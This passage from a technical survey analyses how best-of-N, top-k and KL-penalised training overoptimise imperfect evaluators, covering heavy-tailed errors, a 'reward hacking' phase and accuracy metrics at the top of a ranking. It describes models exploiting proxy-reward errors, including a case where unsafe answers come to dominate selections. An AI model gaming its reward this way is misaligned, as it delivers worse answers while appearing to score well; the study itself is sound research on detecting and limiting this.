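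Good results at small budgets therefore can't guarantee good results at larger ones. For any tested budget, *Whether or Where?* constructs a second quality curve under which selection gives almost the same results up to that budget but eventually does no better than a random pick. Dorner and colleagues prove a more extreme version for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Whenever an evaluator's success rate levels off below 100%, two other evaluators can match it as closely as we like up to a chosen N, even though one ends at a success rate of 0% and the other at 100%.

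We can rule out the collapse to 0% if we know that the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. Dorner and colleagues express this condition as the ROC curve being concave. That curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a cutoff against the share of incorrect answers that do, as the cutoff moves. Even when the condition holds, we can't tell from early results whether accuracy is about to level off or will reach 100%.

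Real evaluators can diverge in this way. Dorner and colleagues had several language models score Qwen3-1.7B's answers to one question from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Best-of-N success rates were almost identical up to N = 3 and then separated. Over the full GSM8K test set, the larger Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-4B performed equally well as evaluators at small N but clearly differed at larger N. The differences are modest, but a developer who tested only at small N would have seen no reason to use the larger evaluator.

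### Top-k selection

A developer who keeps the k highest-scored of K candidates gives them all equal weight and ignores the rest. If α = k/K is the share kept, the expected quality is the average of Q over the top α of the ranking:

(1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1.

When answers to many prompts compete for the same k places, u is a position in the ranking of all those answers, not in a separate ranking for each prompt.

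Whether A or B is better again depends on how selective the developer is. If both rank the same stock, the true quantile of the top 30% averages 0.83 for A and 0.62 for B. B is better if the developer keeps less than 12%. For the top 10%, the averages are 0.86 for A and 0.95 for B, and for the top 1% they are 0.005 and 0.995. A's bad candidates make up only a thirtieth of the top 30%, so a large training set can include them without much harm. Once the developer has chosen α, that share stays the same however large the stock is, whereas under best-of-N the weight on the same candidates keeps growing with the budget.

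The same weighting applies to rejection sampling, where a system draws one candidate at a time and returns the first whose score passes a cutoff. With a cutoff at the 90th percentile, this takes ten draws on average, and if the evaluator is perfect, the returned candidate's average quantile is 0.95. Best-of-10 uses the same number of draws but averages only 0.91, because it returns a candidate even when all ten are poor. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. As the budget grows, the two methods approach the same accuracy.

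### Training with a KL penalty

If developers train with a KL penalty and use the score quantile u as the reward, ideal training gives an expected true quality of

∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The exact solution given earlier uses the exponential weight e^(u/β) where best-of-N uses N u^(N−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* treats both as ways to reweight the original answers by an increasing function of their scores. It shows that at equal KL divergence, the exponential weight gives the highest possible win rate when the evaluator's own scores decide the winner, but the advantage over best-of-N is less than one percentage point.

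At the same KL divergence, best-of-n and ideal training also depend on almost the same part of the ranking. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, which training reaches at β ≈ 0.015. Training then puts 48% of its weight above the 99th percentile, compared with 47% for best-of-64. As before, evaluator A does better than B at low KL divergence and worse at high KL divergence. When ideal training has the same KL divergence as best-of-8, the average true quantile is 0.81 with A and 0.75 with B. At the KL divergence of best-of-256, it is 0.08 with A and 0.996 with B.

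Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used this weighting to study which reward errors do most damage. Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. True rewards r* are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for answers from the starting model, and the proxy reward is a fixed function of the true reward, r = f(r*), that is also uniformly distributed. The theorem then has two parts:

- The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever the errors in f.
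- The expected true reward is ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

An answer whose proxy reward is u has true reward f⁻¹(u), so f⁻¹ is this model's quality curve. The second part follows from writing the expected true reward after training as the average of r* · e^(f(r*)/β) divided by the average of e^(f(r*)/β), then changing the variable from r* to u = f(r*), which is uniform by assumption. Because true rewards are uniform, this expected reward is also the win rate, the chance that an answer from the trained model is truly better than one from the starting model.

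Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to proxies that reverse the order of one part of the range. A "top c% wrong" proxy reverses the best c% of answers and orders the rest correctly. A "worst c% wrong" proxy reverses the worst c% and orders the rest correctly. The formula gives these win rates:

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N with the same KL | No errors | Top 10% wrong | Top 50% wrong | Worst 90% wrong |
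|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | N = 2 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.453 |
| 1.20 | N = 8 | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.603 | 0.615 |
| 3.17 | N = 64 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.515 | 0.983 |

A proxy that orders only the best 10% correctly is nearly perfect at a KL divergence of 3.17, but worse than no training at 0.19. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among high rewards is the key to avoiding overoptimisation, and they build grading rubrics on that principle. The table supports their conclusion for strong training, but errors among lower rewards also matter when training is very weak. They describe a proxy that orders the best 40% correctly as close to optimal, but if it reverses the rest, its win rate at the lowest KL divergence in the table is 0.63 instead of 0.68.

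The "top c% wrong" curves also understate how far the win rate can fall. These proxies only rearrange good answers among themselves, so even unlimited training with the top 10% wrong leaves the win rate at 0.90. With evaluator A, which puts terrible answers at the top, it falls to 0.01. The harm from an error depends on where the answer ranks in the evaluator's scores. Errors about terrible answers are harmless in the "worst c% wrong" curves only because those answers keep low scores.

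Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a more general result for weak training. For a small KL divergence d, the gain in true quality is approximately r · σ · √(2d), where r is Pearson's correlation between score and quality over the whole pool and σ is the standard deviation of quality. A second term, proportional to d, corrects for the shape of the relationship between score and quality. On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, forecasts with both terms were more accurate than those from the correlation alone. They tested the forecasts only up to d = 0.10, about half the KL divergence of best-of-2, so the result supports using the whole-pool correlation only for very gentle optimisation.

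Some assumptions behind the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* matter more than others. The theorem assumes a fixed mapping from true to proxy reward, which gives equally good answers equal scores and so excludes random errors. It therefore doesn't cover Evaluator B, which shuffles most candidates. This is easy to fix, because the calculation works just as well with the average quality Q(u) in place of f⁻¹(u).

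The assumption that the proxy reward is uniform is a bigger restriction. Training on raw scores depends on the gaps between them, whereas best-of-N depends only on their order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, ideal training with a KL divergence of 3.17 puts 58% of its weight above the 99th percentile, compared with 48% for uniform scores. With a few extremely high scores, that share could be much larger. A developer who trains on raw scores therefore needs to know how far apart the top scores are, as well as the quality of the candidates that receive them.

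Real training may also fall short of the ideal solution. Choi and colleagues trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The gain was about half of what the exponential weighting predicted at the same KL divergence.

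## Why errors gather among the highest scores

The earlier example assumed that Evaluator A put terrible candidates at the top. A real evaluator can do the same without any special defect, because choosing the highest score favours overrated candidates as well as good ones. The damage depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors and on whether it makes them about good or bad candidates.

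### The error in a winning score

Suppose again that each score is true quality plus an error, and that the errors average zero over the pool. They won't average zero among the winners, because a candidate can get the highest score by being good, by being overrated, or both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

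q̄ + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)] · (s − s̄),

where q̄ and s̄ are the pool averages. The fraction in brackets shows how far to shrink an impressive score towards the average. With σ_q = 10 and σ_e = 5 it is 0.8. The winner of best-of-64 then scores 26.2 points above the pool average, of which 21.0 points are quality and 5.2 are error.

The highest-scoring candidate is overrated, but it is the best choice available, and adding more candidates still helps. Gao and colleagues point out that if this overrating were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the evaluator's score. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so either the errors followed some other distribution or they were not independent of quality.

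If quality and error are jointly normal, a correlation between them isn't enough to make quality decline as scores rise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the shrinkage factor becomes (σ_q² + c) / (σ_q² + σ_e² + 2c), where c is the covariance of quality and error. This is negative only if c is below −σ_q². In that case, scores correlate negatively with quality over the whole pool, and an ordinary validation would reveal the problem. The paper also shows that the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scored candidates approaches zero even while their quality keeps rising, which is an extreme case of restriction of range.

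### Three kinds of independent error

Other error distributions can behave very differently. Suppose half of the answers are correct and have quality 1, and the other half are incorrect and have quality 0. A correct answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and an incorrect answer scores s when its error is s. If p is the probability density of the errors, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are p(s − 1) to p(s).

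The table compares three error distributions. Gaussian (normal) errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. Laplace errors become rarer by a constant factor with each additional point. Student's t errors have a heavy tail, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

| Score | Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
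|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% correct | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are Gaussian, a score of 8 almost guarantees a correct answer, because an error of 8 is far rarer than an error of 7. But a score of 100 gives almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct when errors are heavy-tailed, since an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99.

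*Whether or Where?* proves the general result for errors that are independent of quality, when quality has a highest and a lowest possible value. With Gaussian errors, the quality of the best-of-N pick approaches the best in the pool as N grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the pool average, the same as picking at random.

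In the Student's t example, the success rate of best-of-N rises to 72% at N = 11, then falls to 66% at N = 100 and 58% at N = 1,000. Even in the favourable Gaussian case, quality improves slowly as N grows. If quality is spread evenly over its range, the gap to the best quality shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log N), so raising N from 100 to 10,000 removes only about 29% of that gap.

When expected quality levels off at high scores, the level it reaches depends on the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive this level for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponentially distributed errors. By their formula, it is 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and 0.58 if the average error is 1.

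When an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, better average agreement delays the decline in quality but does not prevent it. *Whether or Where?* simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with overall correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality declined at every correlation. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

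El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a stricter limit for such errors: select no more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.95, this is the top 33%. In the simulation, this rule seems too cautious, since best-of-32 usually picks from about the top 3%.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The main result on heavy tails comes from an earlier paper. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the expected quality of candidates who score above a threshold, when quality has no upper limit. As the threshold rises, expected quality grows without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, but returns to the pool average if the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not. Kwa and colleagues named the second outcome after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

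Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL penalty does not guarantee protection against heavy-tailed errors. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A model could learn to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise stay as it was. Its average score would rise by about 20, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. If the extreme scores were due to error alone, the answers would be no better than before. The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different kind of model.

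Treating error and quality as independent was a deliberate simplification. *when is goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post on the same results, explains that earlier work had already covered conflicting goals, and that it was more interesting that selection can fail even when error and quality are unrelated. Later work has added the plateau for exponential tails, the behaviour at each finite budget, and a precise condition for safety. *Whether or Where?* shows that if the logarithm of the errors' density is concave, independent errors can never make best-of-N decline, whatever the mix of qualities in the pool. If it isn't concave, there is some pool with just two quality levels in which a higher score can mean lower expected quality.

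Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models had heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that scored high enough to cause the failure they had described. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, but they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

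### Larger errors on worse candidates

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence changes the result. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error at all. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but expected quality no longer grows without limit, because nearly all extreme scores come from middling candidates. (They put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because errors are equally wide throughout the middle band and selection still favours the best candidates in it.)

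*Whether or Where?* gives the general rule for normal errors whose standard deviation σ depends on quality. As N grows, best-of-N converges on the quality level with the widest errors. If that level is below average, selection ends up worse than a random pick. To see why, consider how likely a candidate of quality q is to receive a score near s. This depends mainly on the exponent

−(s − q)² / (2σ²).

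At high scores, a difference in quality changes the exponent by an amount proportional to s, while a difference in the spread σ changes it by an amount proportional to s². As s increases, any difference in spread, however small, eventually outweighs the difference in quality.

In the paper's simulation, the evaluator's errors were about 7.4 times as wide for the worst candidates as for the best. When the overall correlation between score and quality was 0.5, the quality of the selected candidate peaked at N = 4 candidates, then fell by 1.94 standard deviations by N = 512. Even perfect selection could reach only 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so a fall of 1.94 made the final result worse than random selection. At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator had a pairwise accuracy of 82.8%, but quality still peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60. At correlations of 0.9 and above, quality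 did not decline within 512 candidates. When the best candidates had the widest errors instead, quality was still improving at N = 512 at every correlation.

This failure can occur even when errors have equal variances, because distributions with the same variance can have different tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have thicker tails for worse candidates. In this case, if there is no limit to how bad a candidate can be, the expected quality of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

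Dependence between error and quality can also reverse the usual effect of heavier tails, so tail weight alone doesn't predict the harm from an evaluator's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which large positive errors mostly go to candidates with quality near zero, the lowest possible value. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected candidates falls toward zero, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to about a quarter if the density of errors falls as 1/x³, and to about a sixteenth if it falls as 1/x⁵.

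Candidates with wide errors can be very rare before selection. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a safety filter that mistakenly accepts a few unsafe answers, which a reward model tends to overrate more than safe ones. Unsafe answers made up 2.3% of selections at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192, while average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When selections were made at random from the accepted answers, the unsafe share stayed near its original rate, so the rise came from selecting by score and not from the filter's mistakes alone.

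### The highest-scored correct and incorrect answers

When answers are either correct or incorrect, we can study their scores directly, without separating them into quality and error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one. A heavy tail in the scores therefore helps selection if it belongs to the correct answers.

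As in the earlier results on correct and incorrect answers, pairwise accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs decides whether a second candidate helps, and the upper tails of the two score distributions decide what happens at large N. Yano and colleagues combine these into four phases:

| Pairwise accuracy | Answers with the dominant upper tail | Typical success rate as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
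| Below 50% | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Above 50% | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Below 50% | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% |

They call the third phase reward hacking. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the top incorrect score gains on the top correct score as n grows. Setting the two equal gives the crossover scale

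n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_c − σ_w)²) ).

For example, suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. Pairwise accuracy is 73%, and n* is about 259. If both standard deviations are 1.16 instead, pairwise accuracy is still 73%, but there is no crossover. When half of the answers are correct, the success rates of best-of-N are:

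| N | Standard deviations 1.0 (correct) and 1.3 (incorrect) | Both standard deviations 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 71% | 83% |
| 64 | 69% | 89% |
| 256 | 64% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 95% |

A developer who knew only the pairwise accuracy would have no reason to prefer either evaluator, because they are equally good at N = 2. But by N = 1,000, one has a success rate of 95% and the other is only slightly better than a random pick. Beyond about N = 3,500, the second evaluator is worse than a random pick.

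The first evaluator does best at about N = 15, well below n*. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the approximate point where the top incorrect score catches up, not as the best budget. However, it matched the observed optimum well in their simulations, and they use it in a rule for stopping sampling early. In this example, sampling up to n* would give a 64% success rate, compared with 71% at N = 15.

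A small error in estimating the difference in spread can also change the predicted crossover, n*, by orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers were 1.2 instead of 1.3, n* would be about 268,000, and if it were 1.4, n* would be 23.

### Spreads in real reward models

Yano and colleagues measured these spreads on an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem–generator pairs, where a generator is the model that wrote the responses. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

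The paper reports detailed score statistics for three combinations of dataset and generator. Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones with all six reward models on all three combinations. Incorrect answers had the wider spread of scores in 16 of the 18 cases, with standard deviations about 3% to 87% larger than those of correct answers. Both exceptions were Skywork's Qwen3-4B model on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, that model's scores varied more for incorrect answers, as the other five models' scores did.

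Within individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers the wider spread in 71% of cases. Under the normal model, best-of-N should eventually fail in all of these cases. But overall accuracy was higher at N = 8,192 than at N = 32 for each of the four reward models with tabulated results. With Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, for example, it rose from 33% to 39%. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% over the same range. The 71% is therefore better understood as the share of cases that meet the conditions for an eventual decline than as the share where a developer would see one.

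Some crossovers may lie beyond 8,192 candidates. Another reason for caution is that the normal model often fits poorly. On MATH answers written by Pythia-12B, the incorrect answers' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a normal distribution on 45% of problems when scored by Skywork's Llama-based model, and on 23% when scored by its Qwen3-1.7B model.

The variance can also be misleading because it includes unusually low scores as well as high ones. On GSM8K, incorrect answers' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six reward models, so part of their extra spread came from very low-scoring answers, which can't win best-of-N. To find out whether best-of-N will mostly select incorrect answers at large N, a developer has to compare the upper tails of correct and incorrect answers' scores directly.

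## Measures of accuracy at the top

Researchers in AI, drug discovery, medicine and web search have developed different measures of how good an evaluator's highest-scored candidates are. Each measure suits a particular way of using the scores. One evaluator can be better than another on one measure and worse on a second, even when both measures emphasise the top of the ranking.

### Precision, enrichment and tail excess

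A developer who keeps the k highest-scored candidates mainly wants to know what share of them is good, which is the top-k precision. This measure matches top-k selection and needs labels only for the k candidates selected. But it depends on the base rate, the share of good candidates in the whole pool. A precision of 60% is much better than random selection if 5% of the pool is good, but no better if 60% of the pool is good.

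The enrichment factor corrects for this by dividing precision by the base rate. It comes from virtual drug screening, where a program scores a large library of compounds by how likely they are to bind to a protein, and chemists test only the best-scored ones. *WelQrate* (2024), a benchmark for this task, uses the top 100 compounds as the selection. The expected enrichment factor is 1 for a random selection, and the factor is 0 for a selection with no active compounds.

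Tail excess, from *Whether or Where?*, subtracts the pool average instead of dividing by it, so it also works for graded quality. For the top fraction δ of scores, it is

(1/δ) ∫ Q(u) du − μ, from u = 1 − δ to u = 1,

where Q is the quality curve and μ is the average quality of the pool. If 60% of the selected answers are correct and the base rate is 20%, the enrichment factor is 3 and the tail excess is 40 percentage points.

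A negative tail excess means that the top slice is worse than a random pick. *Whether or Where?* produced one by removing the question from a reward model's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and a reward model from the Tulu family scored them. The top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than the pool when the reward model received the question and answer, but 3.1 points less often when it received only the answer. In the answer-only condition, best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256.

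A positive tail excess is less conclusive. If average quality is 0.5 over the whole pool, 0.8 around the 95th percentile and 0.6 in the top 1%, the excess in the top 1% is still positive, but raising N far enough will lower quality.

Dividing by the base rate also limits how high an enrichment factor can go. If 10% of the pool is good, even perfect selection only reaches 10. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, explain why this is a problem for drug screening. DUD-E, a standard benchmark, has on average 61 presumed inactive compounds for each active one, so enrichment can't go much above 60. But they estimate that a virtual screen needs an enrichment of about 1,000 to match laboratory screening of random compounds.

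Their remedy uses Bayes' theorem to turn the ratio around:

enrichment = (share of active compounds above the cutoff) / (share of random compounds above the cutoff).

A researcher can estimate the two shares from separate collections, so the mix of active and inactive compounds in the benchmark no longer matters. The maximum enrichment is 1/δ, where δ is the share selected. For one neural network on DUD-E, the median enrichment in the top 0.1% was 42 by the old formula and 77 by the new one. The same method could work for AI evaluators. A developer would score known correct answers and a random sample of the model's answers separately, then multiply the enrichment by the base rate to estimate precision. This works only if the known correct answers resemble the correct answers that the model writes.

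Even the new formula doesn't make results comparable across pools. For AutoDock Vina, a popular screening program, the median of the highest enrichment at any cutoff was 32 on DUD-E but about 3 on a new benchmark by Brocidiacono and colleagues. The new benchmark has weaker active compounds and draws its random compounds from the same source as the active ones.

### Top-1 accuracy, regret and recovery

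Best-of-N keeps a single candidate, and top-1 accuracy is the probability that this candidate is the best of the N. Every other choice counts as an equal failure. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10, an evaluator that always picks the second has a top-1 accuracy of 0%, the same as one that always picks the fourth.

Regret measures how much quality the wrong choice costs:

regret = average quality of the best candidate − average quality of the selected candidate.

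This measure is 0.01 for the evaluator that picks the second answer and 0.80 for the one that picks the fourth. The distinction matters because evaluators tend to make more mistakes when candidates are close in quality. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare pairs of answers, it was 66.3% accurate on pairs with a small difference in quality and 94.1% accurate on pairs with a large one.

Regret has no natural scale, and it usually grows with N because the best available candidate improves. Under the joint normal model, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality, regret rises from 0.21 standard deviations at N = 4 to 0.47 at N = 64. The quality of the selected candidate also rises over this range, from 0.82 to 1.87 standard deviations above average.

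Recovery removes this effect by comparing the gain achieved with the gain available:

recovery = (selected − random) / (best − random),

where each term is an average quality. In the same example, recovery is 80% at both budgets. It is 0% for an evaluator no better than a random pick, 100% for a perfect one, and negative for one that is worse than random. Recovery becomes unstable when there is little to gain, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also doesn't tell a developer whether selection is worth the cost, since 90% of a tiny gain is still tiny.

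### The best-of-N curve

A developer who hasn't decided how many candidates (N) to select from can plot the expected quality V(N) of the selected candidate for every N up to the size of the labelled pool. A second curve shows the quality of the best candidate among the N, and the gap between the two curves is the regret.

Frick and colleagues reduce the curve to three numbers:

- The peak is the highest quality reached at any budget.
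- The end score is the quality at the largest budget, which is 32 in their tests.
- The error is the squared gap to the best available answer, averaged over budgets from 1 to 32. For answers that are either right or wrong, squaring changes nothing, so this equals average regret.

Reporting only the peak can hide overoptimisation. For evaluator A, which ranks ten terrible candidates highest, the average true quantile peaks at 0.82 and falls to 0.70 by N = 32. A developer can reach the peak only by knowing where to stop. The measured peak is also somewhat too high when there are few labels, because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. The end score doesn't have this bias, but it depends on the budget at which the test stopped.

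### Measures from drug screening and medicine

The enrichment factor has a sharp cutoff. Truchon and Bayly point out in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) that it is insensitive to how a method ranks candidates on either side of that cutoff. They also show that the area under the ROC curve is a poor way to compare methods that need to rank active compounds early. Their alternative, BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC), uses exponential weights. If the good candidates have ranks r₁, r₂ and so on, counted from the top of a pool of K, let

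S = Σ e^(−α rᵢ / K).

BEDROC is then (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min), where S_max is the value with all good candidates at the top and S_min is the value with all of them at the bottom. A larger α puts more weight on the top. Hagg, Reith and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening*, note that at the usual setting of α = 20, the top 8% of the ranking determines about 80% of the score, while at α = 160, the top 1% does.

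Ideal training with a KL penalty gives these same weights when the reward is the score quantile and β = 1/α. They are also close to those of best-of-N when N is near α. For right-or-wrong answers, BEDROC at α = 160 is therefore roughly the success rate of best-of-160, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The expected BEDROC of a random ranking depends on the base rate. In the data of Hagg and colleagues, where 0.32% of compounds were active, it was 0.05 at α = 20. If half the compounds had been active, it would have been 0.50.

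The area under the ROC curve can favour one method when another does better at the top of the ranking. Hagg and colleagues ranked compounds for one protein by their similarity to molecules known to bind proteins with the same function, with and without first compressing the chemical descriptions. Compression lowered the area under the curve from 0.96 to 0.86 but raised enrichment in the top 1% from 30.1 to 33.9, so chemists who could test only the top 1% would do better with compression. Some researchers doubt that separate measures of accuracy at the top are needed. According to *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, a review of the field, Nicholls argued that the area under the curve is sufficient because it correlates with BEDROC in screening simulations. A correlation across many methods doesn't guarantee that the area under the curve will identify the better of any two.

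Medical statisticians have a simpler way to restrict the ROC curve. The partial area, introduced by McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, covers only false-positive rates up to a limit b. McClish's formula rescales it to make a perfect test score 1 and an uninformative one 0.5:

½ · [1 + (partial area − b²/2) / (b − b²/2)].

The partial area under the ROC curve suits a developer who accepts every candidate above a cutoff and can tolerate a known share of the bad ones. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two predictors of poor recovery after a brain haemorrhage, a neurological scale and a blood marker. For false-positive rates up to 10%, the partial areas were 0.031 and 0.030 out of a possible 0.10, with no significant difference. Where the tests caught at least 90% of the poor outcomes, the areas were 0.043 and 0.014, a significant difference.

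The limit applies to the share of all bad candidates that the evaluator accepts, which can be misleading when good ones are rare. In a pool of 1,000 with ten good candidates, an evaluator with a 10% false-positive rate accepts 99 bad ones.

### Measures from web search

People reading search results usually start at the top and may stop at any point, so search researchers give each position less weight than the one above it. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) add up the relevance of the retrieved documents, discount those further down, and compare the total with that of an ideal ordering. The result is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. In its common form, the discounted total for the first k results is

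DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k,

where gᵢ is the relevance of the result at position i. NDCG@k divides this by the DCG@k of the ideal ordering.

NDCG discounts lower positions much more gently than best-of-N does. In a pool of 1,000, NDCG gives position 100 about 15% of the weight of position 1, whereas best-of-64 gives it about 0.1%. NDCG over a whole pool is therefore a poor guide to best-of-N, although a small cutoff k can make it much stricter.

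Top-weighted rank correlations compare two complete orderings. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, start from the observation that Kendall's τ treats disagreements at the top and bottom alike. Their AP correlation is

τ_AP = [2 / (n − 1)] · Σ C(i) / (i − 1) − 1, for i = 2 to n,

where C(i) is the number of candidates above position i that are truly better than the candidate at position i. One misplaced candidate at the very top lowers this ratio a great deal for the next few positions and very little for those far below.

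Vigna (2014) describes a different problem with Kendall's τ. It can be low even when two rankings agree on the important items, because the many unimportant ones add noise. Evaluator B is an extreme case. It orders the best 100 candidates correctly and shuffles the other 900, which gives it a τ of 0.19.

Rank-biased overlap compares the top d items of both rankings at every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · (overlap at depth d) / d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

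The overlap is the number of items in both top-d lists, and p is between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more of the weight near the top.

### Evaluators A and B on every measure

The table applies these measures to the two evaluators and their pool of 1,000 candidates. Where a measure needs a yes-or-no label, the better half of the pool counts as good. Tail excess and recovery use the true quantile as quality. The best-of-N rows treat the pool as representative of a much larger one. B's figures are averages over its random shuffles.

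| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Top-10 precision | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top-100 precision | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top-500 precision | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Enrichment factor, top 1% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Enrichment factor, top 10% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Tail excess, top 1% | −0.495 | +0.495 |
| Tail excess, top 10% | +0.36 | +0.45 |
| Top-1 accuracy, best-of-4 | 96% | 51% |
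| Top-1 accuracy, best-of-64 | 53% | 99.9% |
| Recovery, best-of-4 | 90% | 41% |
| Recovery, best-of-64 | 4% | 99.9% |
| BEDROC, α = 20 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| BEDROC, α = 160 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled partial area, false positives up to 2% | 0.495 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled partial area, false positives up to 10% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| NDCG@10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| NDCG, whole pool | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AP correlation | 0.91 | 0.33 |
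| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Precision can change greatly with k. A developer who keeps ten candidates gets no good ones from A, but one who keeps 100 gets 90 good ones, and A is far better than B at k = 500. A precision figure is therefore useful only if k matches the number of candidates the developer will keep. The same applies to the budget N, α and the limit on false positives.

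AP correlation emphasises the top of the ranking, but it still strongly favours A because it averages over all positions, most of which are far below the ten bad candidates. It also depends on which ranking supplies the positions, and rises from 0.91 to 0.98 if we use the true ranking instead of A's. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9 gives most of its weight to the first ten places and reverses the result.

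Top-1 accuracy should be reported with regret or recovery, as A's results show. A picks the best of 64 candidates more than half the time but recovers only 4% of the available gain, because its mistakes are nearly the worst possible. With 256 candidates, its recovery is −84%.

These measures also depend on which candidates count as good. If only the ten best count, B's enrichment in the top 1% rises from 2 to 100, though its ranking hasn't changed. Top-100 precision becomes 0.10 for both evaluators, because A ranks the ten best candidates right after the bad ones.

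### Ties and averaging

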